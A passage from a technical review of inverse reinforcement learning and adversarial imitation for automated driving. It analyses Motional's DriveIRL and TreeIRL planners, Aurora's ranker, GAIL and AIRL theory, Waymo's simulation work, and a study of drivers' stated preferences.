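where $\tau^*$ is the candidate that the scorer should prefer. Without the squared bracket, this would be the usual maximum-entropy loss. The bracket, known as focal weighting, concentrates training on the recordings that the model gets wrong. Under the usual loss, a recording whose target has a probability of 0.1 counts 22 times as much as one whose target has a probability of 0.9. With focal weighting, it counts about 1,800 times as much.

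The focal loss helps when most of the driving is uneventful, and the car did not move in 29% of these recordings. But it distorts the probabilities. Suppose drivers choose one of two candidates 70% of the time, and the features don't distinguish those occasions from the rest. The usual loss would fit a probability of 70%, while the focal loss would fit 58%. The difference between the two candidates' scores would shrink from 0.85 to 0.32. The planner would still pick the same candidate, but the scores would understate how strongly drivers preferred it.

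Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2023) trained the planner in *DriveIRL* on 182,032 recordings of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours, of skilled drivers in Motional's own cars, mostly on the Las Vegas Strip. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the planner to follow traffic well. Motional later released the recordings as part of the public nuPlan dataset.

Phan-Minh and colleagues chose the target $\tau^*$ by excluding candidate trajectories that might be unsafe, then taking the remaining one closest to the human's trajectory. Without this exclusion, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.036. Some of the caution in the learned scores therefore came from the engineers' choice of which trajectories could be targets.

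### Removing time to collision

Phan-Minh and colleagues removed features one at a time to see which mattered. They let each version drive for ten seconds in each of 1,000 recorded situations, without the safety filter. Removing time to collision raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%, while no other removal raised it above 0.5%.

This does not measure how much drivers care about time to collision. The other features describe only the car's own motion and the vehicle directly ahead, so without time to collision the scorer has no information about other road users. It cannot account for a car about to cut in from the next lane, which even a driver only moderately concerned about collisions would need to see.

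On 3,000 further situations, the scorer alone had a collision rate of 0.003 (roughly nine collisions), which the filter reduced to 0.001 (roughly three). The intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard formula for following the car ahead, had a rate of 0.005 (roughly 15). With so few collisions, the evidence that the scorer alone was safer than the IDM is weak. The scorer was clearly more human-like, with an average distance from the human's driving of 2.35 metres, compared with 4.48 for the IDM.

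The road test was very short. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver took over twice because of how it was driving. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the test rules required it, such as in construction zones. If the filter had made no difference and the car's driving still caused a takeover every 4.4 miles on average, the car would have had a 21% chance of covering 6.9 miles without one.

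### Searching for better candidates

Most candidate trajectories generated by a fixed recipe brake or accelerate too much for the situation, and after the filter removes the dangerous ones, the scorer may have no comfortable option left. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept a learned scorer but replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go.

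The search divides the next eight seconds into 16 steps, with five possible levels of jerk at each, which gives about 153 billion sequences. It tries only 400 of them, returning more often to branches that have given good results. When it reaches a new branch, it estimates the value of the remaining seconds by assuming the car follows the IDM formula. It then passes 100 trajectories from the most visited branches to the scorer.

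To compare branches, the search uses a cost that the engineers wrote by hand. Its main terms at each step are

$$0.05\,j^2 + 0.2\,a^2 + 0.1\,|v_{\max} - v| + 10\,k\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v)^2,$$

where $j$ is jerk, $a$ is acceleration, $v$ is speed, $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit, and $k$ is one if the car has hit the vehicle ahead and zero otherwise. Other terms penalise running a red light, getting within two metres of the vehicle ahead, and stopping too far back. Driving 5 m/s below the limit costs 0.5 per step, braking at 2 m/s² costs 0.8, and hitting a vehicle at a relative speed of 5 m/s costs 250. The engineers had therefore already set a balance between time, comfort and risk before the scorer saw any candidates.

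The scorer learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving. As in DriveIRL, its target was the candidate trajectory closest to the human's. Tomov and colleagues gave more weight to the first few seconds and five times as much weight to errors in speed, because they found that this made the car follow traffic more comfortably. Which trajectories counted as "human-like" therefore depended partly on the weights they chose.

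The researchers tried replacing more of the hand-written search with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Using this policy throughout the search took 912 milliseconds per plan on a laptop, compared with 10 milliseconds for the version with simple formulas. The car needs a new plan at least every 100 milliseconds. The learned policy was also too cautious, so the road tests used the formulas.

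### Simulated traffic and hard cut-ins

Tomov and colleagues tested the planners on 7,051 recorded situations from Las Vegas, and separately on 134 in which another vehicle cut in abruptly at close range. "Search alone" means that the car follows the search's top trajectory without using the learned scorer:

| Planner | Collisions, all situations | Distance from human, all situations | Collisions, hard cut-ins | Within comfort limits, hard cut-ins |
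|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 1% | 3.53 m | 34% | 86% |
| DriveIRL with filter | 1% | 3.56 m | 16% | 75% |
| Search alone | 1% | 3.82 m | 31% | 84% |
| TreeIRL | 1% | 3.75 m | 19% | 87% |

The planners performed about the same in ordinary driving. In the hard cut-ins, adding the learned scorer to the search reduced collisions from about 42 to 25 and made the ride slightly more comfortable. Adding the hand-written filter to DriveIRL reduced them from about 46 to 21 but made the car brake more harshly. The scorer and the filter therefore gave similar protection in these cases.

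The other vehicles in these simulations replay recorded motion and do not react, so the collision counts should be treated with caution. DriveIRL matched the human drivers more closely than TreeIRL across all the situations, so TreeIRL's better balance of safety and comfort did not come from imitating people more exactly.

### Takeovers on the road

The four planners then drove a total of 536 miles in Las Vegas. Tomov and colleagues report miles per takeover, from which the number of takeovers of each kind follows:

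| Planner | Miles | Miles per safety takeover | All safety takeovers | Following the vehicle ahead | Traffic lights | Cut-ins | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 1.43 | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 87.9 | 6.76 | 13 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Search alone | 115.8 | 7.68 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.89 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |

Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL as about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL on the road. This holds for failures behind a lead vehicle, which happened once every 2.57 miles with DriveIRL and never in 268.4 miles with TreeIRL, but the improvement across all safety takeovers was about twelvefold.

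Even the hundredfold figure is uncertain, because it is calculated as if the distance driven without a failure were a measured failure rate. A planner that failed once every 90 miles on average would still have a 5% chance of driving 268 miles without a failure, and it would be only 35 times better than DriveIRL. TreeIRL largely solved the problems seen with DriveIRL, but 11 of its 15 takeovers fell outside the three named categories, so the safety driver still intervened for other reasons about once every 24 miles.

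### What the learned scorer contributed

Comparing TreeIRL with search alone is the fairest test of the scorer, because both used the same search, hand-written cost and smoothing software. The takeover rate was lower by a factor of 2.3 with the scorer. If takeovers were independent, the 95% interval for this factor is about 1.1 to 4.7, so the scorer probably reduced takeovers, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

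About half of that reduction came from traffic lights, where takeovers fell from 5.2 to 1.5 per 100 miles. The reason is unclear, since the search in both planners already penalises running a red light. The scorer could not have reduced takeovers for cut-ins, because the planner using search alone had none.

The hand-written parts made a bigger difference. Adding the safety filter to DriveIRL cut its takeover rate by a factor of 4.7 without any change to the scorer. Search alone, which had no learned scorer, needed fewer than a fifth as many takeovers per mile as DriveIRL without the filter. The search did use a neural network to predict where other vehicles would go, so its success was not due to hand-written code alone, but that network does not contain a cost function learned from drivers.

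It is harder to say how much the search itself contributed to TreeIRL's twelvefold gain over DriveIRL, because the planners also differed in other ways. Their scorers were trained with different measures of closeness to the human driver, and they used different software to turn the chosen trajectory into one the car could follow. In tests with DriveIRL, its own version of this software took a median of 60 milliseconds, while TreeIRL's took 14. Tomov and colleagues had sensibly picked the version that worked better with each kind of planner.

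The scorer's effect on comfort depends on how comfort is measured. The people in the car reported jerky driving every 2.83 miles with search alone and every 13.42 miles with TreeIRL. But the car's data showed sharp taps on the brake almost equally often, every 1.08 miles with search alone and every 1.11 miles with TreeIRL. Mild discomfort braking, identified by a classifier trained on human judgements, was about half as frequent with TreeIRL. The scorer seems to have made the ride feel better, but by less than the reports of jerky driving suggest.

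### Takeover rates as evidence

A safety driver takes over when the car seems about to do something dangerous. Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in simulation and found that a substantial number were not needed to prevent a collision. They argue that takeovers are still useful because they reflect how safe the car feels to someone inside it. This argument is reasonable for judging a taxi ride, but a twelvefold reduction in takeovers need not mean an equal reduction in crashes.

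This discretion may explain much of the difference between the simulated and road results. In 717 simulations of the full driving system before the road tests, DriveIRL had a front collision in 5% of runs and TreeIRL in 3%. The gap was far wider on the road. A driver who had seen DriveIRL brake late a few times might well have started to take over earlier, and sudden braking during takeovers would also have made DriveIRL's ride less comfortable.

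The paper doesn't mention any attempt to keep the safety driver and test engineer from knowing which planner was in control, and Motional was testing its own software. Both facts could have biased the counts, which depend on judgements made in a second or two. A stronger test would assign planners to trips at random, conceal the assignment, and have people from outside the company review every takeover.

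The planners also chose only how fast to drive along the centre of a lane, so the tests did not cover lane changes, merging or steering around a parked van, where a learned cost would have to score many more options. Tomov and colleagues suggest also learning the cost used in the search from drivers, which might remove the need for a separate scorer. In these tests the learned cost was used to choose among candidates that the engineers' cost had already favoured, but it would then also have to account for safety and progress.

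### Aurora's fixed rules and learned ranker

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the southern United States, uses a similar design on a much larger scale. Drew Bagnell, who co-founded Aurora and co-authored the Pittsburgh taxi study, calls it a proposer-ranker system in *AI Alignment* (2024).

The ranker learns from expert drivers using maximum-entropy IRL. For situations that the experts rarely or never met, people label simulated tests instead. These labels reflect what reviewers think the lorry should do, which may differ from what a driver would have done.

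The system proposes only trajectories that a lorry can physically drive, and it enforces more complicated rules, such as staying on the roadway, when it ranks those trajectories. Aurora calls these requirements, which are fixed in advance, invariants. Urmson (*Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, 2024) explains that the company writes clear traffic laws into the system and leaves subtler questions, such as how quickly to slow down after being cut off, to the part that learns from experts. Aurora calls this combination Verifiable AI.

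The learned ranker and the rules can disagree at stop signs. People commonly roll through them, so a cost function that accurately explained their driving would favour rolling through too. A rule that the lorry must stop overrides that preference. Recovering drivers' preferences exactly would be undesirable here, and Aurora's design limits the effect if the ranker does so.

### Which of Aurora's claims have published data

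Aurora's accounts explain how the design works but include no experiment that isolates the ranker. In *The Future of AI in Self-Driving*, Anderson (2024) claims that Verifiable AI is more effective than a purely rule-based system and more efficient than a single end-to-end network, but gives no results for any of the three. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) again describes combining rules with learning from experts, as part of a broader argument that the lorries are acceptably safe.

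Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, argues that separate internal predictions make the system much easier to check. If a lorry fails to move off at a green light, engineers can find out whether it missed the light, misread the colour, predicted that another driver would run a red light, or made a bad decision. They can also test whether it recognises a green light without trying every possible arrangement of traffic around it. This is a good argument for separating perception from planning, but Bagnell gives no measurements to support the claim that doing so exponentially reduces the data needed.

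Bagnell also reports that Aurora simulated fatal tractor-trailer collisions that occurred between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022, and concluded that none would have happened with its system driving. The article doesn't give the number of collisions. The result also depends on how the other simulated vehicles react when the truck behaves differently from the one in the accident report.

There are more data on the complete system. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 and no collisions "attributed" to the system. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts the total at 440,000 miles by June, and Aurora (2026) again reported no attributed collisions in its second-quarter results. If that report covers all 440,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as about one attributed collision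 every 147,000 miles. The count also leaves out any collisions for which Aurora considers someone else responsible.

In June 2026, the safety company Edge Case announced that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case, a structured argument that Aurora's lorries are safe enough to operate. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole argument and a sample of its claims, and found that evidence supported them. Aurora paid for the review, and its chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he had no influence over the report. The announcement does not include a separate assessment of the ranker.

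Crash rates from driverless operation don't depend on a safety driver's judgment, and outside researchers can compare them with human crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars in four US cities had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. But crash rates depend on the sensors, predictions, fixed rules and choice of roads as well as the planner. Aurora would need to compare its ranker with a hand-tuned one in an otherwise identical system to find out what the ranker adds.

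## Simulation experiments with adversarial imitation of human drivers

Motional's scorers learned by comparing human trajectories with candidates from hand-written or search-based generators. Adversarial imitation replaces the generator with a second learner, a policy that drives in a simulator and whose driving gradually becomes harder to distinguish from a human's. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation because a partly trained policy crashes too often to test on public roads.

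### How the policy and the discriminator train

The standard method is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It trains two neural networks, the driving policy and a discriminator. The discriminator looks at a state-action pair, meaning a situation and the action taken in it, and outputs the probability $D$ that the pair came from a human. Each round of training has four steps:

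1. The policy drives in the simulator, which records its state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of these pairs and human ones, raising $D$ for the human pairs and lowering it for the policy's.
3. Each simulated pair earns the policy a reward of $-\log(1-D)$, which is larger the more human the pair looks.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly so that it earns more reward.

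Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the policy, but the reward is the same. The full objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is the policy's causal entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much the training favours random behaviour.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

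$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the occupancy measure, which records how often a driver is in each state and takes each action there. Suppose human drivers spend 2% of their time close to the lane edge and the policy spends 8%. Then $D$ is 0.2 near the edge, and the reward there is 0.22. If humans spend 60% of their time in the middle of the lane and the policy 50%, the reward there is 0.79, so the policy earns more reward by moving back to the middle. Behaviour cloning lacks this signal because it never trains on the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

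### Matching states and actions instead of features

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from maximum-causal-entropy IRL. They showed that fitting a cost to an expert and then solving the forward problem with that cost produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure, provided that the cost can be any function of states and actions and that nothing penalises complicated costs. The costs are Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match, one for each state-action pair. The weights in the Pittsburgh taxi model were also Lagrange multipliers, but they enforced a match on the averages of 22 features. GAIL trains the policy to match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without first finding the cost.

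GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a smooth measure of difference, between the policy's occupancy measure and the drivers'. The best discriminator's score gives this divergence up to a constant. An exact match would be a bad target with limited data, because the policy would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings, and most situations a driver could meet are missing.

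Unlike Abbeel and Ng's method, GAIL doesn't depend on a list of features. Its discriminator can detect speeding past a school even if nobody thought to define a feature for it, as long as the state includes the school.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure move, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the simulator, about as much as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

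### Why the finished discriminator is not a cost function

When the policy matches the human drivers, the two occupancy measures in the formula are equal and $D$ is one half everywhere. Every state-action pair then has a reward of 0.69, whether the car is cruising gently or braking late. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) concludes that this makes the discriminator unsuitable as a reward. Training a new policy on it would not favor one way of driving over another.

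Stopping the training early doesn't help. Before the optimum, the scores depend on the policy's current faults as well as on what humans do. Suppose the policy overcorrects and is now near the lane edge only 1% of the time. $D$ there rises to two thirds and the reward to 1.10, which is higher than the reward in the middle of the lane. The human recordings haven't changed, but someone who read the scores as preferences would conclude that drivers like the edge.

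### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues changed the form of the discriminator so that a reward would survive the training. Their method, AIRL, uses

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's own probability of the action, which the computer already knows. Only $f$ has to be learned. At the optimum $D$ is still one half, but that now requires $e^f = \pi(a\mid s)$, so $f$ equals the log probability of the action.

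Left unrestricted, $f$ is the extreme case of Cao and colleagues' theorem, a reward that fits perfectly but only restates the drivers' choices.

Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The terms in $h$ have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any shaping and leave $g$ as a reward to use elsewhere. Fu and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, given three conditions:

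- The true reward depends only on the state and not on the action.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- The possible moves connect the states closely enough. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must join every state to every other.

The third condition fails in the chessboard city from the theory section because no junction leads to both black and white junctions. Letting cars wait at even one junction fixes this, as it did in Kim and colleagues' result, because that junction then leads to itself and to its neighbours.

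The first two conditions are harder to meet in traffic. Drivers probably mind harsh braking and steering, which are actions unless the state includes the car's acceleration. As with the cost maps, a reward based on position alone can't represent a dislike of changing lanes. Other drivers may or may not yield, so the same action can have different outcomes. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also guarantees recovery of the reward up to a constant only when the true reward depends on the state alone.

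Fu and colleagues tested transfer on toy tasks. In one, an agent learned to reach a goal in a maze, and then the opening in the wall moved to the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With rewards that could depend on the action, the agent went back along its old path, which was now blocked. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run and then lost the use of two legs. Retraining on the state-only reward gave a score of 130, well above the −59 from reusing GAIL's policy but less than half the 316 from retraining on the true reward.

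Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also lower performance when the training and test environments are the same. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

Zhao and Liang tested their AIRL model of Shanghai taxi routes on new destinations in the same road network, which was a weaker test of transfer than the maze experiment.

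### One learned car among recorded ones

Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained GAIL on the NGSIM recordings of both Californian motorways. In their simulator, the learned policy controlled one of the recorded cars, setting its acceleration and turn rate ten times a second for ten seconds. The policy received 51 numbers, including the car's speed and lane position and the distance and closing speed of objects along 20 beams around it. The other cars replayed their recorded motion, but braked if they were about to hit the policy's car from behind.

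Each model was run 20 times on each of 1,000 scenes, and the results were published as charts. For about the first two seconds, behaviour cloning had a smaller position error than GAIL, but its errors then built up while GAIL's trajectories stayed more stable. GAIL also collided less, and it was the only learned method that stayed on the road for long stretches. The GAIL policy with a memory of earlier moments had the lane-change rate closest to that of human drivers.

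The GAIL policy with memory collided about as often as a rule-based controller that should never collide, so the collision rates overstate the danger. Kuefler and colleagues suggest that the collisions happened because the surrounding cars mostly couldn't react.

On straight road, the same policy kept alternating between slight left and slight right turns, so its jerk and turn rates matched human driving poorly. One likely reason is that the discriminator evaluated each moment separately. Each slight turn looks human on its own, and only the repeated alternation distinguishes the policy from a human driver.

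GAIL's good results may also be partly due to the simulator's rules. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or reversed, and the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive. At $D = 0.5$, a crash halfway through a run loses 50 steps of 0.69 each, or about 35 in total. The policy would therefore learn to avoid crashes even if the human recordings contained no information about them. The reward $\log D$ ranks state-action pairs in the same order but is always negative, so crashing might increase the total reward by ending the run. Kuefler and colleagues didn't test how much of the improvement came from this incentive to avoid ending a run early.

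### Filling the road with learned drivers

A simulator for testing an automated car needs dozens of learned drivers that react to one another. A policy trained as the only learned driver in traffic works badly when copied to many cars. Each copy's small errors put its neighbours in situations that the recorded cars never created, so the neighbours make larger errors and the disturbance spreads.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (2018) introduced PS-GAIL, in which a single policy drives many cars during training, each with its own view of the road. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe et al., 2020) describes training it on the US-101 recordings, adding ten cars to the simulation every 200 rounds and then fine-tuning with 100 cars. As the number of controlled cars grew, position error rose quickly for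 a policy trained with only one controlled car and much more slowly for PS-GAIL.

The method assumes that every driver has the same reward and that this reward doesn't depend on what other drivers are doing at the time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true of real traffic. People differ in how much they value a smooth ride, for example, and someone may want to change lanes only if others are not doing so.

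Reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL) adds penalties to the discriminator's reward. The penalty is $R$ for a collision or for being more than 10 centimetres off the road, and $R/2$ for braking harder than 3 m/s². If a car does several of these at once, only the largest penalty counts. In a smoother version, the off-road penalty starts to grow half a metre from the edge, and the braking penalty starts at 2 m/s².

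RAIL had fewer collisions, less off-road driving and less hard braking than PS-GAIL, as expected, because it was trained with penalties for all three. Its lower position error over 20 seconds is more informative, because no penalty directly targeted it. But the penalties reflect their designers' preferences, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues say. The designers set the penalty for two time steps of hard braking equal to that for one time step in a collision, rather than inferring this ratio from drivers.

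### Unstable training and average drivers

GAIL's reward changes every round. In the lane-edge example, the same behaviour earned 0.22 in one round and 1.10 in a later one, so a policy can swing from one fault to its opposite. When learned policies control many cars, the traffic changes as well, and *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (2023) attributes GAIL's worse performance with several agents to this.

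Bhattacharyya and colleagues needed several measures to keep PS-GAIL stable. They replaced the usual discriminator with a Wasserstein critic, which gives an unbounded score instead of a probability. They trained the critic 40 times for each policy update and kept old simulated driving in its training data so that it wouldn't fit only the latest policy. They also normalized the rewards to have an average of zero, which should remove most of the automatic bonus for staying in the simulation.

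Another common failure is mode collapse, in which the policy learns a few common behaviours and drops the rest. Suppose 90% of drivers go straight at a junction and 10% turn right. If a policy always goes straight, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its behaviour and the drivers' is only about 5% of the maximum. The policy also never receives the high reward that the discriminator would give for turning right, because it never tries it.

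In traffic, the policy may learn to drive like an average driver. Bhattacharyya and colleagues simulated drivers on an oval track with four known styles: aggressive, passive, speeding but keeping a long gap, and slow but tailgating. GAIL kept each car's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards the average. A variant called Burn-InfoGAIL, which first inferred the style from a short stretch of the car's earlier driving and passed it to the policy, had the lowest error over most of each 30-second simulation.

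### Waymo's planner

*Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) applied adversarial imitation to driving on city streets. It used ten million ten-second recordings from more than 100,000 miles that Waymo's cars drove in San Francisco. As with other recordings of Waymo's cars, software rather than a human may have done some of the driving.

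A search over the road map first picks a route, and the policy then drives along it. Ordinary GAIL learns by trial and error which actions raise the discriminator's score. Waymo's simulator is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change in an early action would alter the car's later positions. Training can therefore pass the discriminator's gradient back through the whole drive, a method called model-based GAIL. Bronstein and colleagues also combined model-based GAIL with behaviour cloning.

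They tested the policies on 82,198 recorded situations along the original route, and on 18,593 along a route that the recorded car had not been trying to follow. A run succeeded if the car followed the route without colliding or leaving the road:

| Training | Success, original route | Collisions, original route | Off road, original route | Success, new route | Collisions, new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
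| Behaviour cloning | 94.2% | 4.60% | 0.75% | 80.3% | 11.09% |
| Adversarial | 97.5% | 1.20% | 0.77% | 88.1% | 4.78% |
| Both | 98.2% | 0.77% | 0.37% | 89.7% | 4.41% |
| Recorded driving | 98.6% | 0.05% | 0.26% | – | – |

Adversarial training cut collisions on the original route by about three quarters but did not change how often the car left the road. Adding behavior cloning halved the rate of road departures. The combined policy collided about 15 times as often as the recorded cars, although Bronstein and colleagues point out that it reached 99.6% of the recorded success rate. That percentage overstates how close the policy is to human driving, because most of the recorded failures were departures from the route.

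The results on new routes are harder to interpret because the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion and could not react to the policy. Bronstein and colleagues let the eight nearest road users react in 4,406 busy scenes, and the combined policy's collision rate on new routes fell from 14.1% to 7.3%. The replay therefore seems to have caused about half of the collisions in these scenes.

### Pruning unrealistic traffic with Symphony

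The reacting road users came from Symphony, a traffic simulator (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Symphony still uses the discriminator after training. It runs 16 copies of a scene in parallel, and every two seconds the discriminator scores each copy for realism. Symphony then deletes the less realistic half and duplicates the other half.

This pruning made collapse worse, because copies with easily simulated behaviour tended to survive. With pruning, cloned drivers made too few right turns. Igl and colleagues fixed this by first drawing a route for each car from a model of real cars' routes and giving that route to all the car's copies. The discriminator can then remove copies that turn right clumsily, but it no longer affects which cars turn right.

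They trained on 1.1 million recordings of Waymo's own and tested on 10,000, with two learned cars in each scene. The last column measures how far the mix of turns differs from the real one, with lower numbers being better:

| Method | Collisions | Time off road | Distance from recording | Mismatch in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 16.7% | 2.16% | 5.80 m | 2.8 |
| Cloning, pruning | 1.8% | 0.35% | 4.83 m | 5.3 |
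| Cloning, pruning, routes | 1.8% | 0.34% | 4.30 m | 1.2 |
| Model-based GAIL | 5.3% | 0.83% | 7.32 m | 1.9 |
| Model-based GAIL, pruning, routes | 2.4% | 0.70% | 4.69 m | 2.4 |

The recorded traffic itself had a "collision" rate of 1.0%, mostly a matter of sensor errors and of treating vehicles as boxes.

With pruning and routes, cloning did better than model-based GAIL. But this version of cloning also trained on the simulated driving left after pruning, so it was adversarial too. The important steps seem to be training the model on its own driving and filtering out the unrealistic parts, and using the discriminator's score as a reward is only one way to do that.

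A planner in a real car could not use the pruning in the same way, because Symphony evaluates two seconds of driving after they have happened, in a scene where the replayed cars follow their recorded futures. That is acceptable in a traffic simulator, which is meant to produce believable scenes. Errors still build up in longer simulations. In 20-second runs, the version with cloning, pruning and routes collided in 7.8% of scenes, compared with 2.4% in the recordings.

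### Competition from token and diffusion models

These experiments date from 2017 to 2022. Many newer traffic simulation models use methods from language modeling. They divide each vehicle's motion into short pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and predict every vehicle's next token from the scene so far. Others are diffusion models, like the one in Zhou and colleagues' predictor.

Token models learn from recordings without a discriminator and are less prone to mode collapse. If a token model gave right turns zero probability, its training loss would be infinite as soon as a recorded car turned right, whereas GAIL would incur only a small penalty. But predicting recorded tokens is a form of behaviour cloning, so errors can compound. Closed-loop fine-tuning addresses this by letting the model drive and then training it on the situations it gets into, guided by the recorded trajectory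 or a reward. This gives the model GAIL's main advantage over cloning, and the trajectory or reward can stay fixed from one round to the next.

Rahmani and colleagues count the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge among the field's major benchmarks. Each entrant generates 32 continuations of a recorded scene, and the score depends on how probable the real continuation is, judging by those 32. TrajTok, a token-predicting model, won the challenge in 2025.

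Adversarial methods are still useful. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review new ones from every year between 2020 and 2024, though for imitation in general rather than for driving. Pruning like Symphony's would also work with a token model, since it needs only several simulated futures and a discriminator to compare them. According to Rahmani and colleagues' 2026 survey, popular simulation platforms such as SUMO and CARLA typically still use simple rules or replayed recordings for the surrounding traffic, so any learned driver would be a change for many users.

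### Taxi drivers who seem to change their minds

Researchers have also used adversarial imitation to study how taxi drivers look for passengers. In *cGAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) first fitted ordinary maximum-entropy IRL to one Shenzhen driver, separately for the east and west of the city. The driver seemed to prefer fast roads and unpopular areas in the east, but slow roads and popular areas in the west. About 90% of drivers had significantly different weights in different places.

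Zhang and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on location, but their explanation of the example suggests that drivers could have the same motive everywhere. The popular areas in the east are congested, while in the rural west a slow or popular road offers a better chance of finding a passenger. A driver who wanted the next fare as soon as possible would therefore behave differently in the two places. The weights changed because speed and popularity had different effects on how soon a driver could find one.

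The cGAIL model gives its networks information about the location, how familiar the driver is with it, how far it is from the driver's home, and the driver's working hours. One model can then learn from every driver and predict a particular driver's behavior in areas that driver rarely visits. On three months of records from 17,877 taxis, cGAIL was on average 36.2% more accurate than the comparison methods. It is useful for predicting where an empty taxi will go, even without knowing whether the driver's motives really vary across the city.

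### Realistic traffic and drivers' motives

GAIL's theory suggests that a simulator can produce realistic traffic without containing the drivers' motives. A policy that perfectly matches the drivers' states and actions matches only their behaviour, and every reward that explains that behaviour is consistent with the policy. The two slip-road drivers from the theory section, one who fears hard braking and one who dislikes pushing in, would produce the same recordings in the town and so the same GAIL policy.

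This matters because engineers build such simulators to test cars that may not drive like the recorded ones. Suppose a new automated car always stops fully at a junction and waits two seconds longer than people do. Some drivers behind it would wait and others would squeeze past. In the recordings, a patient driver and one who merely feared a collision might have followed at the same distance. A simulator could reproduce those distances perfectly and still mispredict how many drivers would squeeze past.

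Researchers could test whether an imitator learns more than drivers' habits by using simulated drivers whose rewards they know, much as the oval-track experiment used drivers of known styles. They would train the imitator on traffic in which 90% of drivers yield, move both it and the original drivers to traffic in which only half yield, and compare how often each pushes in. If the original drivers pushed in less often but the imitator still did so 95% of the time, it would have learned their habits without the aversion to hard braking that produced those habits.

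## Studies of what drivers and passengers say they prefer

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the way people drive as evidence of what they want. But the owner of an automated car will be a passenger, and someone who enjoys slipping into small gaps may hate it when a computer does the same. Researchers can test for this difference by asking people how they liked a ride, or which of two trajectories they would choose.

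### Rating your own driving without knowing it

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students each drive a 9.6-mile track in a simulator, with 14 tasks such as changing lanes when the car ahead slowed down. In a later session, each student rode in a simulated automated car that repeated some of these tasks in four styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

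The students didn't know that one of the driving styles was their own. To hide this, Basu and colleagues changed the scenery and the order of the tasks. They also smoothed out jitter caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering, because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from the jitter.

The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Basu and colleagues used features such as headway, braking distance and turning speed to score how defensive each style was. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four test tasks.

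Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% of the students also failed to identify their own style. In defensiveness, the style they thought was theirs correlated more strongly with the style they preferred (0.86) than with their real one (0.40). Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the students gave both ratings in the same interview, so some may have assumed that a ride they liked must resemble their own driving.

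The preference for defensive driving is also less general than the average suggests. Six students chose their own style as their favourite or joint favourite on all four tasks. Someone picking one style at random for each task would do this once in 256 times. The preference for defensive driving was statistically significant on only two tasks. It reversed on another because several students had left more room than the defensive car did but preferred a smaller gap. The statistical test also seems to treat each student's four tasks as independent, which would make the p-value too small.

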